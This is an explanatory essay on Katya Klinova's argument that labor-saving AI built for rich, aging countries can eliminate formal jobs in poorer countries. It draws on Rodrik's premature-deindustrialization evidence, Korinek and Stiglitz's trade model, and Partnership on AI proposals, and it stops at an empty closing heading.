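# Katya Klinova's argument that labor-saving AI threatens development in the Global South

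## Export-led growth and premature deindustrialization before AI

Katya Klinova, who works on AI and economic development at the United Nations, argues that AI built to save labor in rich, aging countries can harm poorer countries that need jobs for growing populations. Firms in rich countries want machines that replace scarce, expensive workers. She warns that when those machines spread, they can eliminate formal jobs (registered employment with legal protection and usually regular pay) in places that have few of them, and close a route out of poverty.

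At Google, Klinova designed and carried out growth strategies for the company's early AI products, according to the OECD's profile *Katya Klinova*. Her graduate research at Harvard examined how advances in AI would affect the growth prospects of low- and middle-income countries, the World Bank's term for all countries below its high-income threshold. She then led the work on labor and the economy at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, and founded its AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative. She later moved to the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, where Aspen Digital's profile *Katya Klinova* lists her as head of AI for humanitarian and development action.

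Klinova's argument is part of an older debate among development economists about whether poor countries can still grow rich the way East Asia did. Many of these economists had become pessimistic before the debate turned to AI.

### Why factory exports raised incomes in East Asia

A poor country's main advantage in trade is cheap labor. Under export-led growth, its firms use that labor to undercut foreign rivals and sell abroad, then move into products that require more skill and machinery and pay better.

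In *Prospects for global economic convergence under new technologies* (2022), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik explains why factories suited export-led growth. Much factory work needs little schooling, so employers can hire large numbers of people straight off farms. Factories can export their goods, so their sales do not depend on what poor neighbors can afford. And productivity in organized, modern manufacturing tends to catch up with the world's leaders whatever a country's policies, institutions or geography. The fastest-growing countries of the past moved a third or more of their workers from farming into manufacturing. The move raised output because a factory worker produces more than a farm worker, and output rose further as the factories improved.

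South Korea is the standard example of export-led growth. From the early 1960s, its government offered new manufacturers credit and tax incentives and pushed them to export early, as Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, recount in a chapter of Ing and Rodrik's *The New Global Economic Order* (2026). East Asian governments continued such support only for firms that showed results, often in export sales. What managers and workers learned in one industry helped them enter the next, and exporting meant that toys, garments, cars and steel could grow one after another without waiting for demand at home. Korean income per person rose from about $1,200 in 1960 to about $8,700 in 1990, according to the economist Angus Maddison's historical series, which uses 1990 international dollars (these adjust for what money buys in each country). Manufacturing's share of Korean jobs rose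 until 1989 and only then began to fall.

### Rodrik's evidence that the route has narrowed

Most countries that later tried export-led growth gained less from it. The main evidence comes from Rodrik (2015), *Premature deindustrialization*, published online that year and in the *Journal of Economic Growth* in 2016. The title phrase, which Rodrik borrowed from earlier writers, means that manufacturing's share of jobs or output peaks earlier, and at lower incomes, than it did in today's rich countries.

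Some decline is normal. As a country grows richer, manufacturing's share of its economy first rises and then falls, partly because people spend more of their money on services and partly because factories learn to produce more with fewer workers. Rodrik's question was whether that hump had moved. He used data on 42 countries, rich and poor, from around 1950 to the early 2010s, and fitted this equation:

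share = β₀ + β₁ ln P + β₂ (ln P)² + β₃ ln y + β₄ (ln y)² + country effect + period effect

P is population and y is income per person. The squared income term lets the curve bend downward, peaking at ln y = −β₃ / 2β₄. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as geography. The period effect then measures how much manufacturing a country has in a given decade, compared with what its income and population would have implied in the 1950s.

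After 2000, manufacturing's share of jobs in the average country was 11.7 percentage points lower than in a comparable country in the 1950s. A second dataset, which covers 87 countries but starts only in 1970, shows a drop of 6.5 points since the 1970s, close to the 7.3 points in the main sample over the same period.

Rodrik then allowed the relationship between income and manufacturing's share of jobs to differ before and after 1990. Before 1990, the share peaked at 21.5 percent, at an income of $11,048 per person in 1990 international dollars. After 1990, it peaked at 18.9 percent, at $4,273, an income about 60 percent lower. South Korea passed $4,273 around 1980, on Maddison's figures, and its factory employment kept rising for most of the next decade.

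The result for jobs is statistically solid because the 95 percent ranges for the two incomes, $8,785 to $14,017 and $3,831 to $4,735, are far apart. The income at the output peak also fell, from $47,099 to $20,537, but the ranges are wide and overlap. For individual countries, Rodrik put the turning point at around $14,000 in Britain, Sweden and Italy and around $700 in many sub-Saharan African countries, though he picked the turning-point years by eye and offered the comparison only as a rough guide.

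The averages combine regions that differ greatly. The table gives the change in manufacturing's share, in percentage points, from the 1950s (the 1960s for Africa) to the years after 2000, with income and population held constant.

| Region | Share of jobs | Share of output, constant prices |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | −9.6 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Asia | +0.4 (not significant) | +4.4 |
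| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

Rich countries lost factory jobs but maintained their factory output. Latin America lost both, and its job losses were worse than those of rich countries. Asia avoided both losses. Rodrik left Mauritius out of the African figures because it is a strong exporter of manufactures, and the African job losses disappear if it is included. When he split the whole sample by what countries export, exporters of manufactures had smaller job losses than other countries and no significant fall in output.

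That pattern pointed him toward trade. In a rich economy that sets its own prices, fast productivity growth in factories makes goods cheaper, people do not buy enough extra goods to make up for it, and factory employment shrinks. A small developing country takes its prices from the world market. If its factories become more productive they can sell the surplus abroad, and they hire. In Rodrik's model of such a country, manufacturing's share of jobs rises or falls with the sign of

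p + m − n

where p is the change in the world price of manufactures, m is productivity growth in the country's own manufacturing and n is productivity growth in the rest of its economy. Suppose factories improve by 3 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, but world prices for factory goods fall by 3 percent. The sum is −1, and the country deindustrializes even though its factories are getting better.

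Rodrik concluded that labor-saving technology explains most of the loss of factory jobs in rich countries, while trade and globalization probably mattered more in developing ones. These explanations overlap, because the equation treats a fall in world prices the same way whether it results from China's rise, a country's tariff cuts, or automation in rich-country factories. Rodrik did not claim to have separated these causes.

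By 2022, Rodrik had shifted his emphasis and called technology "probably more important" than globalization as a reason why latecomers struggle. He reasons that a country that can make a product with either many workers or many machines sensibly chooses workers. Then innovation abroad makes the machine-heavy method cheaper, and the world price drops. The labor-heavy method no longer covers its costs, and the machine-heavy one requires capital and skills that the country lacks. He cites work by Laurie Reijnders and co-authors on global supply chains, which found that workers with little education received 32 percent of all labor pay in those chains in 1995 and about ten percentage points less by 2007.

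### Two challenges to the finding

An average across countries gives Malawi as much weight as China. Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets (2016), in *The importance of manufacturing in economic development*, a working paper from the UN's industrial development organization, added the developing countries' figures together instead. They found that manufacturing's share of output had fallen in the average country since about 1990, but not in the developing world as a whole, and that manufacturing's share of jobs there had risen. Both results hold because manufacturing output had become concentrated in fewer countries. By Rodrik's own figures, China's share of the world's manufacturing output rose from 2 percent in 1990 to 18 percent in 2013.

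The job figure depends partly on how one counts Chinese workers. With the International Labour Organization's lower count, the combined share is flat from 1990 to 2010 instead of rising. Either way, global demand for factory workers in poorer countries had not disappeared.

Haraguchi and colleagues find the same lower and earlier peaks in manufacturing as Rodrik, but they disagree with him about the cause. They blame the failure of many countries to build up manufacturing while a few industrialized rapidly. Yet manufacturing would also be concentrated in a few countries if the leaders had crowded the others out, since Senegal loses any order that goes to Guangdong instead, however well it is governed. The combined figures for developing countries are harder to reconcile with the view that technology is to blame. Up to 2012, labor-saving machinery had produced no net fall in manufacturing's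 share of jobs across the developing world, so a fall caused by AI would be new.

Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021) made the other challenge with later data in *A manufacturing renaissance*, assembling a database of 51 economies that runs to 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, manufacturing's average share of jobs rose from 11.9 to 13.4 percent in developing Asia and from 7.2 to 8.4 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, but kept falling in Latin America. Using much the same equation as Rodrik, and again leaving out Mauritius, they estimated that the African share was 1.9 percentage points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s. That would reverse more than half of the decline Rodrik had measured.

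The evidence for an African recovery is fragile, since the recovery disappears when Kruse and colleagues restrict the sample to the African countries Rodrik had used. The underlying job counts are also unreliable. For Ethiopia, one national survey implied that manufacturing jobs grew by 2.7 percent a year, while surveys of small firms over nearly the same years implied 14.6 percent. More importantly, Kruse and colleagues traced most of the new jobs to small unregistered firms, which apparently served domestic customers, and productivity in African manufacturing grew by only about 0.1 percent a year in the 2010s.

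Rodrik stressed this in his reply, noting that Ethiopia raised manufacturing from 2 percent of jobs in 1990 to nearly 10 percent in 2018, but that very little of the increase came in the formal firms where one would expect productivity to catch up. Kruse and colleagues are more hopeful, since some unregistered firms use modern techniques and could grow. Their evidence so far shows that Africa is not simply losing factory work. It does not show a return of the kind of factory work that made South Korea rich, and Klinova is worried about formal jobs in particular.

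### The turn to services at home

Some economists never accepted that manufacturing had to lead development. In a 2015 VoxEU column, Uri Dadush denied that it is the only sector able to reach a large scale in world markets or the main one capable of sustained productivity growth. Rodrik and Stiglitz favor services more reluctantly. In their 2026 chapter, they credit industrialization with the great growth successes of the past but think it can no longer employ enough people. Sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population, now about 630 million, will grow by 740 million by 2050.

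They propose investment in the green transition, which they doubt will create enough jobs by itself, together with a policy for services. The policy would focus mainly on shops, transport, care and other local services, where most new jobs already appear, often in tiny informal businesses. It would focus less on the services that India and the Philippines sell abroad, such as software and back-office work, because those need educated workers.

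First, governments would help larger firms in these sectors hire less-skilled people. In 2018, the Indian state of Haryana made an informal deal with the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber, easing regulations and sharing lists of unemployed young people in return for hiring. The deal reportedly created more than 44,000 jobs in under a year. Governments would also give the more promising small businesses access to better inputs and methods. Agruppa, a social enterprise in Bogotá, pooled street vendors' orders for fruit and vegetables. A World Bank evaluation found it promising, but it could not expand fast enough and closed. The last part of the plan is investment in technology that lets less-skilled workers take on harder tasks instead of replacing them.

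Rodrik and Stiglitz admit that even if all this works, growth will probably be slower than East Asia's was. Service methods are harder to copy than factory methods. Local services can also only grow together, because a shop depends on its neighbors' incomes, while a garment exporter can expand whatever happens at home. Rodrik had already described how, in many countries that grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s, rising demand drew farm workers into urban services, but growth faded because those services did not become more productive.

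The main doubt about the plan is whether it can raise their productivity "without destroying jobs", which a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, calls "the hard part". If each worker in a town's shops can serve 20 percent more customers and sales rise by only 10 percent, the shops need about 8 percent fewer workers. An exporter could look for more buyers abroad, but the shops can sell more only if incomes in the town rise or lower prices bring in more trade. Rodrik and Stiglitz place some hope in technology that expands the range of tasks less-skilled workers can do, but they concede that most innovation happens in rich countries, whose needs will almost certainly differ from those of poorer ones.

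## Klinova's argument, step by step

Klinova starts from a problem that Rodrik and Stiglitz concede: rich countries develop most new technology, and do so for their own needs. She argues that aging, limits on immigration, and taxes push those countries toward machines that replace workers, and that these machines cost little to copy once a company has paid to develop them.

### Why rich countries develop machines that replace workers

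Employers in aging countries struggle to find staff, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found that aging workforces lead to more automation. But the world as a whole has no shortage of workers. In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity* (2021), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Klinova blames immigration limits for much of the incentive to automate. Klinova (2023), summarizing the chapter, calls the resulting labor shortages "artificial".

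Here Klinova draws on the development economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that immigration barriers distort the price of labor. Suppose a restaurant in a rich country pays $30,000 a year for a job that someone abroad would gladly move there to do for $15,000. The restaurant cannot hire that person, so it saves money by buying a machine that does the job for $20,000 a year. With open borders, it would hire the worker instead. Klinova relays Pritchett's complaint that AI researchers, some of the scarcest talent in the world, end up making decent jobs harder to find.

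Taxes also favor machines. In *We can shape policies to steer AI towards inclusive growth* (2021), an article for the OECD's AI policy site, Klinova cites an estimate that the United States taxes labor at an effective rate of 25 percent and software and equipment at 5 percent. If those rates worked as simple surcharges, they would raise the cost of a $100 worker to $125 and the cost of a $110 machine to $115.50. The employer would buy the machine even though the worker is cheaper to society. Low interest rates add to the effect because companies usually pay for machines up front.

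Her case does not rest on aging alone, because taxes and interest rates would favor machines in a young country too. The demographic part also applies outside rich countries. A columnist in the South African weekly Financial Mail (2026) attributes China's automation to "demographic panic" and notes that China installed more industrial robots last year than the rest of the world combined. The columnist worries about South Africa for a reason close to Klinova's, which is that countries with too few jobs will be able to buy machines developed in a country that is running out of workers.

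Klinova also thinks AI researchers would lean toward replacing people even if prices were right. They measure progress by whether a model matches or beats a person at some task, and they have few tests of how well a model helps a person work. In *Responsible AI Economics with Katya Klinova & The Partnership on AI*, an episode of the podcast *How AI Happens*, she objected that the field uses its best minds to economize on "the world's most abundant resource, which is human labor."

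The economist Robert Seamans questioned this premise at a 2021 event that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, transcribed as *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*. He and his colleagues had asked AI start-ups what their products were for. Most named better predictions, handling data or new capabilities, and fewer named cutting labor costs. The survey was done before ChatGPT, and it recorded what sellers intended, although buyers decide whether to cut staff. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that AI developers were mostly trying to replace workers when Klinova was writing.

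### The self-order kiosk in South Africa

At the same event, Klinova showed a photograph of self-order kiosks in a fast-food restaurant in South Africa. She said companies had developed the kiosks for California and the rest of the United States, and could then install them anywhere so cheaply that workers could not compete, however low their wages. South Africa's unemployment rate had been 29 percent even before the pandemic. She used the photograph, which she had taken from Twitter, as an illustration because there were "no graphs and no data" on how far automation spills over into developing countries. A touchscreen menu does not need AI, but the economics of copying would be the same for AI.

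In an invented example of those economics, a restaurant chain spends $150 million developing a kiosk that does the work of one cashier. Each kiosk costs $10,000 to buy and install, lasts five years and needs $700 of maintenance a year. If the chain borrows the $10,000 at 5 percent and repays it over five years, the payments are about $2,300 a year, so each kiosk costs about $3,000 a year including maintenance. The chain first installs 5,000 kiosks in a rich country. Spreading the development cost over those kiosks for five years adds $6,000 to the yearly cost of each.

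| | Kiosk, per year | Cashier in the rich country | Cashier in the poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chain recovers its development cost | $9,000 | $30,000 | $4,000 |
| Afterward | $3,000 | $30,000 | $4,000 |

In the rich country, the kiosk is worth having from the start, and the chain earns back its $150 million in a little over a year. In the poorer country, a kiosk would cost $5,000 a year more than a cashier if its share of the development cost were included, but it costs $1,000 less without that share. The chain does not have to earn back the $150 million before installing kiosks there, because once that money is spent, only the $3,000 matters to its next decision. A company that served only the poorer country would never have developed the kiosk, because 5,000 of them would save just $25 million there in five years. The kiosk that displaces workers in the poorer country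 was therefore developed because wages were high in the rich one.

The example also shows that Klinova's phrase "however low" is too strong. A cashier who costs $2,500 a year keeps the job, because someone still has to buy and maintain each kiosk. South Africa is a favorable case for her argument because its formal wages are high for the region. Her claim fits software better, since a company can often run another copy of a program on equipment it already has.

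High borrowing costs can also keep the cashier employed. If a local chain in the poorer country has to pay 20 percent interest, the same kiosk costs about $4,040 a year, slightly more than the cashier. A multinational may be able to borrow at home for 5 percent. In the OECD article, Klinova describes a multinational that automates everywhere after solving a labor shortage in one place. On these numbers, the foreign chain would replace its cashiers and the local one would keep them, at least until it lost customers to its rival.

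Tax may also work the other way in poorer countries. According to Global Issues' *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024), many developing countries have corporate tax systems that discourage automation. Some machines do not spread even when they are old and cheap. A columnist for the South African news site Daily Maverick (2026) observed that drivers in virtually all advanced economies now fill their own tanks. Attendants still do that work in South Africa, and the columnist found it hard to imagine a station there trying self-service. So a low cost of copying makes it possible for a machine to spread, but whether it does depends on wages, interest rates and politics.

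### Who gains from the kiosk

Klinova calls a technology labor-saving only if it lowers the demand for labor across the whole economy, indirect effects included. A kiosk that eliminates a cashier's job may also make lunch cheaper, and customers then spend the savings on other things, which creates work for other people. She does not oppose automation as such. In her chapter, she accepts that jobs will disappear, provided that better ones replace them and the displaced workers can realistically qualify.

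Whether that happens depends on how much the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for automation that displaces workers but adds little to productivity. Klinova's usual example is the self-checkout machine. In the invented case above, the kiosk is a large improvement in the rich country, where the chain saves $27,000 for every $30,000 of wages it stops paying. The same kiosk is a so-so technology in the poorer country, where the chain saves $1,000 for every $4,000. Most of the other $3,000 pays for equipment, which the country probably imports. Even if the chain passed on the whole saving in lower prices, its customers would gain only a quarter of the spending money the cashier lost.

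The poorer country could still gain overall if the cashier soon found other productive work. That is reasonable to expect where employers are short of staff, but much less likely in a country with 29 percent unemployment. This is why the demographic mismatch matters so much to Klinova's argument.

Prices may not fall at all if one company controls the technology. Suppose the chain buys its kiosks from a foreign supplier that has no serious rival. The supplier could charge a license fee of nearly $1,000 a year in the poorer country, and the chain would still prefer the kiosk to the cashier. The saving would then leave the country as the supplier's profit.

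A government can tax the winners from automation and support the losers when both live under its authority, but a cashier in Johannesburg has no claim on taxes collected in California. Klinova writes in her 2023 summary that even if a country manages to tax its technology companies enough to replace its citizens' wages, prevailing norms allow it to give foreigners none of the money. In the OECD article she adds that people who lose their livelihoods in poor countries will try to move to rich ones. Immigration limits, by encouraging automation, would then increase the pressure to migrate, though she cites no study for that link.

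### Losing exports without adopting AI

The kiosk displaces someone who serves local customers, and it has to be physically there to do so. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe a different loss, which can happen to a country that never installs a single machine. (Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has also written with Klinova, and she commented on this paper, so the two arguments did not develop in isolation.)

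In another invented case, a clothing company buys shirts from a factory in a poorer country for $6 each, delivered. Labor accounts for $2, cloth and other costs for $3, and shipping and tariffs for $1. Making the shirt in the company's own country would cost $9, including $5 for labor. Then AI-guided sewing machines reduce the labor cost at home to $1.50 a shirt and add 40 cents for equipment. The shirt now costs $5.90 to make at home, so the company moves its order there, even though the factory in the poorer country is as good as it was before.

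That factory can keep the order if it cuts its price by a little more than 10 cents, which means cutting pay by about 5 percent. If the cost at home later falls to $5, pay has to fall by half. Either way, the country's terms of trade get worse, meaning its exports buy fewer imports. In Rodrik's equation for a small developing country, this is a fall in p, the world price of manufactures.

Korinek and Stiglitz show with a simple model that such losses can outweigh a country's gains from a richer world. World output is

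Y = K^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital, including people's skills, L is unskilled labor and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The developing country has only labor, and it exports what that labor makes. It earns, per worker,

w = (1 − α)(K/L)^α

Automation raises α. The world then produces more, because it relies more on capital, which is abundant, but labor receives a smaller share of the output. For a small increase in α, wages fall whenever K/L is below e^(1/(1−α)), because the drop in labor's share then outweighs the gain in output.

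Suppose K/L is 3 and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by 12 percent, and the income of the labor-exporting country falls by 7 percent. With much more capital per worker (above about 5.3 when α is 0.4), the output gain would be large enough for a further step of automation to raise wages.

The model covers the short run. In the long run, Korinek and Stiglitz argue, automation makes capital more profitable, so people accumulate more of it, which pushes wages back up. If labor is the only thing the world cannot produce more of, and the return on capital settles at its old level, workers end up better off than they started. They can still lose permanently if land or natural resources are scarce enough to hold back growth, or if skilled workers take the gains. A poor country that exports textiles to pay for imported food might not be able to wait for wages to recover.

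Countries that depend on natural resources face a similar risk. AI that helps factories and power grids use less oil would help the climate but could impoverish an oil exporter. Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI to produce winner-takes-all markets, because a program is expensive to write, costs almost nothing to copy and often improves with its users' data. A few companies in a few countries could then serve the whole world. East Asian exporters caught up partly by learning existing methods from others, which becomes harder when private companies keep the most valuable knowledge to themselves.

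Domestic policy cannot fully repair these losses, because the winners live in other countries and the country as a whole has less to redistribute. The export argument is more troubling than the kiosk argument in one respect, since a government can tax or ban kiosks to keep its cashiers employed but has no such power over a shirt factory in Ohio.

### Acemoglu's "inappropriate technology"

At the 2021 event, Klinova quoted Acemoglu's warning that AI could become "the mother of all inappropriate technologies" for poorer countries. The term comes from economists of the 1970s and 1980s, who used it for inventions that suit the rich countries where they originate but do little for places with many workers and little capital. Acemoglu (2020) gives India and Brazil as examples of countries where capital is relatively expensive and the right technology would make good use of labor. Rich countries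 have no reason to develop such technology for them. He compares AI to farm research, which for a long time produced seeds for temperate climates that did not help tropical farmers.

Acemoglu's worry is somewhat different from Klinova's. If a machine doesn't suit a poor country, companies there won't buy it, and the country only misses out on the better tool that nobody developed. Klinova's kiosk does harm because companies do buy it. Both worries apply in cases like the invented one, where the machine is just cheap enough for a company to want but saves too little to make up for the lost wages. Acemoglu's worry also applies to exports, through the fall in world prices that Rodrik described.

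Acemoglu thinks the outcome is avoidable. The Green Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s gave poor countries high-yield rice and wheat bred for their own conditions, and he credits people in those countries with much of the intellectual leadership. He wants something similar for AI, with tools for teaching, health care and small farms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, nearly reverses the worry about imported machines. He endorses a model by Rafael Latham-Proenca in which advanced AI puts productive knowledge into machines such as self-driving tractors and crop-spraying drones, so poor countries catch up by acquiring them. The main obstacle is the cost of financing the machines, so on this view the high interest rate that protected the cashier's job in the invented example would keep the whole country poor.

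Much of the disagreement over Klinova's argument arises because people have different machines in mind. The argument is persuasive for machines that do the same work a person did, such as a kiosk that takes the lunch orders a cashier used to take. It has little force against machines that increase output, such as a drone that gives a country more food by saving a harvest.

### Kiosks and the services that were to replace factories

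Because of premature deindustrialization, Rodrik and Stiglitz look to local services for the jobs that factories no longer provide. Unlike an exporter, a restaurant in Johannesburg doesn't compete with businesses in Ohio for customers, but it can still replace its cashier with a kiosk designed there. Klinova's two favorite examples, the order kiosk and the self-checkout machine, both replace workers in the kind of business that was supposed to provide those jobs.

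Jobs at the larger companies in these sectors are most at risk. Rodrik and Stiglitz want governments to help these companies hire less-skilled workers, but these companies can also most easily afford kiosks and have enough branches to make them worthwhile. Street vendors will not buy kiosks, so automation could eliminate formal service jobs first and leave the informal ones. African manufacturing has similarly added most of its recent jobs in small unregistered firms.

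South African retail will lose about 334,000 jobs by 2030 as smart kiosks and other technology replace or supplement cashiers, floor staff and managers, according to a forecast that Daily Maverick (2025) described as educated speculation. The forecast also projects more than 570,000 new jobs in health care and social assistance and more than 260,000 in construction, so total employment could grow. But Klinova argued on the podcast, speaking about skills in general, that people who lose the old jobs often can't get the new ones. A cashier may find work on a building site fairly quickly, but would need years of training to become a nurse.

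## What Klinova asks of AI developers and governments

When a cashier can't move into the jobs that the economy creates, people in public debate usually expect the worker to retrain and the government to provide a safety net. Klinova and Korinek (2021) object in *AI and Shared Prosperity* that this leaves too little responsibility with the companies that build the technology. They observe that people in the field regard a biased or opaque AI system as unacceptable but often treat the loss of millions of jobs as something society must adapt to.

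### Why developers would be responsible

Klinova and Korinek compare job losses to pollution. A power plant that emits carbon does not pay for the damage, so it emits too much. A carbon tax would correct this, but they argue that even without one, the plant's owners have a moral duty to cut emissions. Market prices also don't reflect how income is distributed. A company that replaces its staff does not pay for the lost livelihoods or the strain on families and towns. Until a law makes companies take those harms into account, Klinova and Korinek want developers to do so themselves.

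The comparison is imperfect because part of what a laid-off worker loses goes to other people as lower prices or higher profits, and their gains may exceed the worker's loss. Within one rich country, an economist could reasonably reply that the company should automate and the government should compensate the worker. That fails for a worker in a poorer country whose government cannot tax the company that gained. The case for holding developers responsible is therefore stronger when the affected workers live abroad, although Klinova and Korinek make it for domestic workers too.

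### Seven questions about a chatbot

To help developers act on this duty, Klinova and Korinek wrote seven questions that people without economics training could use. One of their examples is a chatbot that replaces customer-service agents.

| Question | Klinova and Korinek's answer for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| 1. Which workers will the system displace, and where? | Customer-service agents around the world, with major centers in the United States, India and the Philippines. Most have formal jobs with predictable hours and pay. |
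| 2. For which workers will it create demand, and where? | Engineers, salespeople and managers, mostly graduates in a few places. They will probably be fewer than the agents, because one chatbot company can serve many clients. |
| 3. Will the company sell more because its prices fall or its quality improves, and whom will it then hire? | Cheaper support may lower the price of its main product, which would somewhat raise its demand for all kinds of staff. |
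| 4. What happens to its suppliers? | They provide fewer workstations and less office space, but more of other inputs if the company's sales grow. |
| 5. What happens to its competitors, and where? | They may lose customers and cut staff. |
| 6. Will it disrupt complementary businesses, and where? | Probably not much. |
| 7. How will wages adjust? | They will fall for unskilled workers and rise for AI engineers. Owners of capital will also gain, so inequality will probably increase. |

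Where jobs are lost and created matters as much as how many. Suppose an American company replaces 1,000 customer service agents in Manila with a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer hires 100 people in California. The company lowers its prices, and its American customers spend the savings on other things, creating another 1,000 jobs in the United States. A developer who reported only the net gain of 100 jobs worldwide could call the chatbot good for employment, even though the Philippines lost 1,000 jobs.

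In Klinova and Korinek's other example, a driverless vehicle delivers groceries, and the workers it displaces fare better. Stores would need more people to pick and pack orders, especially if households that used to do their own shopping switched to delivery. Many of the drivers could take those jobs, since they require about the same skills as driving a delivery route and would be at the stores. The new chatbot jobs, by contrast, could be outside Manila.

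Their answer about wages fits the United States better than Asia. They expect laid-off agents to push down the pay of unskilled workers, but Rodrik and Stiglitz see the services that India and the Philippines export as work for educated people. If that is right, a laid-off agent in Manila would mostly compete with other educated workers, and the country would lose some of its better jobs.

Klinova and Korinek intend the questions to show the direction of each effect, but they don't offer a way to calculate its size. They warn that effects passing through international trade and supply chains are the hardest to estimate. These effects are among those that matter most to poorer countries.

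### Why augmentation is not enough

Many AI companies promise that their products will augment workers, making each one more productive, instead of replacing them. Klinova and Korinek show that augmentation can still eliminate jobs. In their example, a new tool lets each worker produce 10 percent more an hour. The company may then need more workers or fewer, depending on how much more it can sell.

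Suppose labor is the company's only cost, wages stay the same, and the company passes on its whole saving to customers. Each unit now takes 1/1.1 as much labor as before, so the price falls to 1/1.1 of its old level, a cut of about 9 percent. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Sales are multiplied by 1.1^e. Each worker produces 1.1 times as much, so employment is multiplied by

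1.1^e / 1.1 = 1.1^(e−1)

Employment grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If the company can't increase its sales, it needs about 9 percent fewer workers (Klinova and Korinek say 10 percent). Workers fare worse if the company keeps half of the saving as profit.

| Response of sales to price (e) | Change in employment, whole saving passed on | Change in employment, half passed on |
|---|---|---|
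| 0 | −9% | −9% |
| 0.5 | −5% | −7% |
| 1 | 0 | −5% |
| 2 | +10% | about 0 |

The right-hand column also applies to a company that passes on all of its savings but spends only half of its budget on labor, because its price then falls half as much. In that case, some of the missing jobs may appear at its suppliers.

An AI tool that creates jobs at the first company to adopt it can eliminate jobs across the industry. A single exporter in a poorer country can win customers from rivals abroad, so its price elasticity of demand (e) is high. But if every call center in Manila and Bangalore buys the same tool, they can't all take customers from one another. The effect on jobs then depends on how much more customer service the world wants when the price falls.

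At the GovAI event, Klinova complained that anyone could use the label "augmentation," including companies whose products raise output by tracking workers' movements and denying them breaks.

### From targets to a checklist

In *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, a research agenda the Partnership on AI published in May 2021, Klinova, her colleague Stephanie Bell and their co-authors proposed shared prosperity targets. These are commitments by AI companies to measurable effects on the number, quality and distribution of good jobs, and they were meant to separate honest claims from empty ones. The proposal was modeled on carbon targets, and companies could adopt the targets voluntarily or under pressure from governments.

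One measure Klinova and her co-authors considered is labor's share, the wages a company pays divided by the value it adds. If a new system raises value added from $10 million to $12 million and wages from $6 million to $6.6 million, workers earn more, but their share falls from 60 to 55 percent. The researchers would calculate the share separately for different groups of workers, because high executive pay could hide cuts among lower-paid workers. They would also include suppliers, so that a company could not improve its figure by outsourcing badly paid work such as labeling data.

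A developer's largest effects may occur at the companies that buy its products. A chatbot company with 300 well-paid engineers could report a high labor share even if its product had eliminated 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Klinova and her co-authors recognize this but do not settle how far a developer's responsibility should extend. The agenda consists largely of questions for further research and contains no finished target that a company could sign.

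*Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, by Klinova and Bell, proposed regulation that would require AI companies to measure and disclose how many jobs they had created or eliminated, and how many they had made better or worse. Regulators could then reward products that complement workers and tax those that cut labor costs without adding much to productivity. Klinova and Bell expect the publicity and incentives to lead companies to set their own targets.

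The proposals do not specify whether a regulator should count jobs in other countries. The US government has little reason to penalize a company whose chatbot eliminates jobs in the Philippines and lowers prices for Americans. Disclosure would help poorer countries only if companies had to report the effect on jobs in each country and some government was willing to act on those reports.

The Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) were less ambitious. They list ten signs that an AI system may help workers and eighteen that it may harm them, and recommend practices for the companies that develop or use it. To inform the guidelines, the Partnership asked workers in India, sub-Saharan Africa and the United States to keep journals and give interviews about AI in their jobs. The workers appreciated some of the tools, but the systems often left them less room for judgment,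 empathy and creativity.

Several items on the checklist reflect Klinova's concern for poorer countries. It favors systems that suit lower-income places and lists moving jobs away from places with few opportunities as a risk. The guidelines also focus on formal jobs, and growth in informal work does not offset their loss. If a kiosk replaced 100 cashiers, the loss would count in full even if all 100 became street vendors.

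The Partnership on AI's *Step 2*, which contains the checklist's instructions, tells assessors to mark a sign as present unless they think its likelihood is zero. The chatbot would get one mark for raising productivity and another for eliminating the core tasks of a job. Most products will have some marks of each kind, so a company can use the checklist to start an internal discussion more easily than to settle one.

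### What governments could do

Klinova also wants governments to change companies' incentives. Taxes and immigration limits encourage automation, so governments could tax labor and capital more evenly and let more workers cross borders. The 2021 agenda includes the idea of rotational programs, in which people from poorer countries would work abroad temporarily. Employers who could hire these workers would have less need to automate.

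At the GovAI event, Klinova called it "scary" for a government to tax a technology in advance because it seemed likely to displace workers, and Bell and Seamans expected a special tax on AI to distort investment. The disclosure proposal partly avoids this problem because regulators would measure the effect on jobs before taxing anything.

Governments also pay for much of the basic research that companies later turn into products. Klinova wants them to fund research that could lead to technology that complements workers. Benchmarks that measure how much a person accomplishes with an AI system's help would also steer researchers toward such technology, but Klinova finds these benchmarks lacking. For poorer countries, the Partnership on AI wanted research into tools for informal and rural workers, who produce little of the data that developers use to train AI and so get few products designed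 for them.

Seamans suggested that governments could buy technology only from companies that had adopted the Partnership's framework. Klinova replied, "I would love that." She said that officials who wanted to buy worker-friendly products would otherwise have little information except the sellers' marketing.

Governments of poorer countries can do less on their own. Their research budgets are small, and developers abroad give little weight to their tax policies. The 2021 agenda therefore suggests that they be selective about which foreign AI systems they welcome. It also raises the possibility of international agreements, perhaps modeled on trade rules, that would ban or restrict some uses of AI across borders. Most of Klinova's other measures depend on rich countries. Those countries might reform their taxes to help their own workers, but persuading voters to admit more foreign workers would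 be much harder.

### Who has taken up the proposals

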